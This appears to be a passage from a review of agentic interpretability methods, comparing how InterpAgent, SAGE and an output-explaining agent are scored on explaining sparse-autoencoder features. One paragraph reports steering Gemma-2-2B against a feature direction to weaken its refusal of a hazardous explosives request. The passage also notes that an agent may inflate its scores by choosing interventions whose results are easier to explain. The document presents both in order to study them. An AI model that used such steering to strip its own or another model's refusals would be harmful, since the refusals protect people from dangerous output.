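InterpAgent, the system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, reports much better results from revising explanations. It starts with a single-pass explanation and revises it up to four times, testing each version on prompts that should or shouldn't activate the feature. It ranks explanations by seven metrics: detection, fuzzing, two measures of how well the explanation's text fits the examples, a language model's overall rating, and a significance test and an effect size that compare the feature's activations on the two kinds of prompt. Steering is optional and doesn't count towards the ranking, so InterpAgent's main results are also about predicting activity.

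| Model used by InterpAgent | Features | A revised explanation ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |

These numbers don't clearly show that revision helps, because one original explanation competes with four revised ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. Claude's result is only two features better than that, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. The 80% baseline is a little too high for InterpAgent, because revisions of the same explanation resemble each other and so act like fewer than four separate attempts. If they were practically identical, the chance level would be closer to 50%. A fair test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new prompts.

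The metrics are also noisy. For the feature that responds to informal French, two revisions had almost the same wording, but the prompts written for one activated the feature much more than the controls did (effect size 1.39), while the prompts written for the other activated it less than the controls did (−0.72). Revising costs 34 times as much as a single pass, though still under one cent per feature with GPT-4o mini.

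InterpAgent did use an intervention in a safety case study. A user asked for features about explosives, and the system found a candidate that separated hazardous prompts from harmless ones. It then steered instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B against that feature's direction, which weakened the model's refusal of a hazardous request. The model still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. This is decent evidence that the direction contributes to refusal on that topic, but it comes from one direction and one target prompt. It also doesn't show that the agent's explanation was better than a single-pass label, because the agent used the intervention as a check after the search.

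### When the score fits the experiment

Two other agents did much better than non-agentic methods when scored on tasks similar to the experiments they ran. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that writes texts to test several explanations of a feature, then revises the explanations according to the activations. They measured whether a model could use the explanation to write new text that activates the feature, and whether the explanation predicts activations on existing text. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer they tested, the score for writing new text rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.59 with the agent. The prediction score rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

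Designing experiments can help a lot, but how much it helps depends on the test. SAGE's agent spends its whole run writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature, and it improved most on a test of nearly the same task. However, its experiments change only the input.

The agent in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, intervenes on the feature, and can choose the strength, token position and prompt. It writes separate explanations of what activates the feature and what the feature promotes, and a third of how the two are connected. To score the explanation of the output, a judge marks which tokens fit it:

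$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{increases in logits that fit} - \text{decreases in logits that fit}}{\text{all increases in logits}}$$

Suppose that amplifying a feature raises the logit for "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The explanation "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader "words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. An explanation of when the feature is active would get no credit here unless it also described the effect of amplifying it.

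On 100 features, the agent scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a non-agentic method that explains the same kind of token changes. On a set of 250 features, revision raised the agent's average from 32.5% to 69.5%. But the agent sees this score after every round, has up to ten rounds and keeps its best result. It can also change the prompt or the strength, which changes the tokens it has to explain. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding interventions whose results are easier to explain. When Liu and colleagues had a second model judge the final explanations, it agreed on 87% of the pass decisions, but this checks only the judge, not the choice of interventions.

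A separate test is more convincing. It used the agent's explanations and scores to choose which features to steer with on AxBench, where the steering results were held out. Across different numbers of features kept, this method did 23% better than using every feature and 31% better than filtering by the output score from Arad and colleagues. The explanations therefore contained useful information about the features' effects, although non-agentic explanations might have worked as a filter too.

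Liu and colleagues also show how much a label based only on activity can miss. Among 215 features with good explanations of both input and output, 71% had different input and output meanings. Most of these differences were modest. For example, one feature is active on tourism and promotes the names of destinations. In 7% of the 215, they found no clear connection between the two meanings. One such feature is active on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

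### Weak agents, poor calls or the wrong scores

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that current mechanistic tools don't give agents clear gains, and they call this an open challenge. They cite results from Karvonen and colleagues, which didn't cover intervention calls. Studies of agents that do run experiments suggest three possible reasons for the mixed results.

Weak agents are part of the problem. In the SAE benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability, and even strong agents misread their own measurements. Running more experiments didn't make up for this. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score with about 39 test texts per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 and came seventh. But the same model read the results in both versions of Haklay and colleagues' study, so weakness at reading results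 can't easily explain the tie there. The agent would have to be weak at designing experiments in particular.

Poor calls could produce that weakness, since an agent that relies on the flawed description of `run_patching` could easily design a bad test. Better tools may also matter more than extra freedom. Liu and colleagues let Claude Code run and adjust the same kind of pipeline with no token limit. It scored 54.8% on output explanations, below their own agent's 66.7%, and used about 17 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough, since Claude Code was run on only 25 features and used a different underlying model. But poor calls don't explain why Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent neglected steering, because its tool automatically set the strength, which is the hardest argument to choose.

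For features, the best-supported explanation of when intervening helps is how the agent is scored. Agents scored on predicting activity gained little or nothing from being able to intervene, while the agent scored on effects gained a lot. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their agents could read activations during the search but couldn't steer. The best agent came close to the expert-chosen features at separating the concept from other text (92.9 against 98.9), but the best steering score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the expert features. Even a single feature can differ sharply in activity and effect. The Portuguese feature that GPT-5.6 Sol chose scored 4 out of 200 for how prominent it was among active features, but it steered slightly better than the expert's choice. Nobody has repeated the benchmark with a steering tool available during the search, so it isn't clear how much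 of the gap such a tool would close.

The evidence is less clear for circuits. On target models whose mechanisms were known, HyVE's results got worse for two of its four models without the validation stage, so interventions probably help some agents. This doesn't show that the agent has to choose the interventions itself. AuditBench also found, for hidden behaviours, that a tool can return useful evidence without making the agent more successful.

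A cleaner experiment would give one agent free choice of its interventions, give a second the same number of results from a standard set, and give a third the results that the first obtained. A separate model would then read each explanation and predict the effects of interventions that none of the agents had seen. If the first and third agents did equally well and both beat the second, the benefit would come from the experiments the first agent chose, and designers could run the most useful ones in advance. If the first agent beat the third, choosing each experiment in response to the last would have helped.
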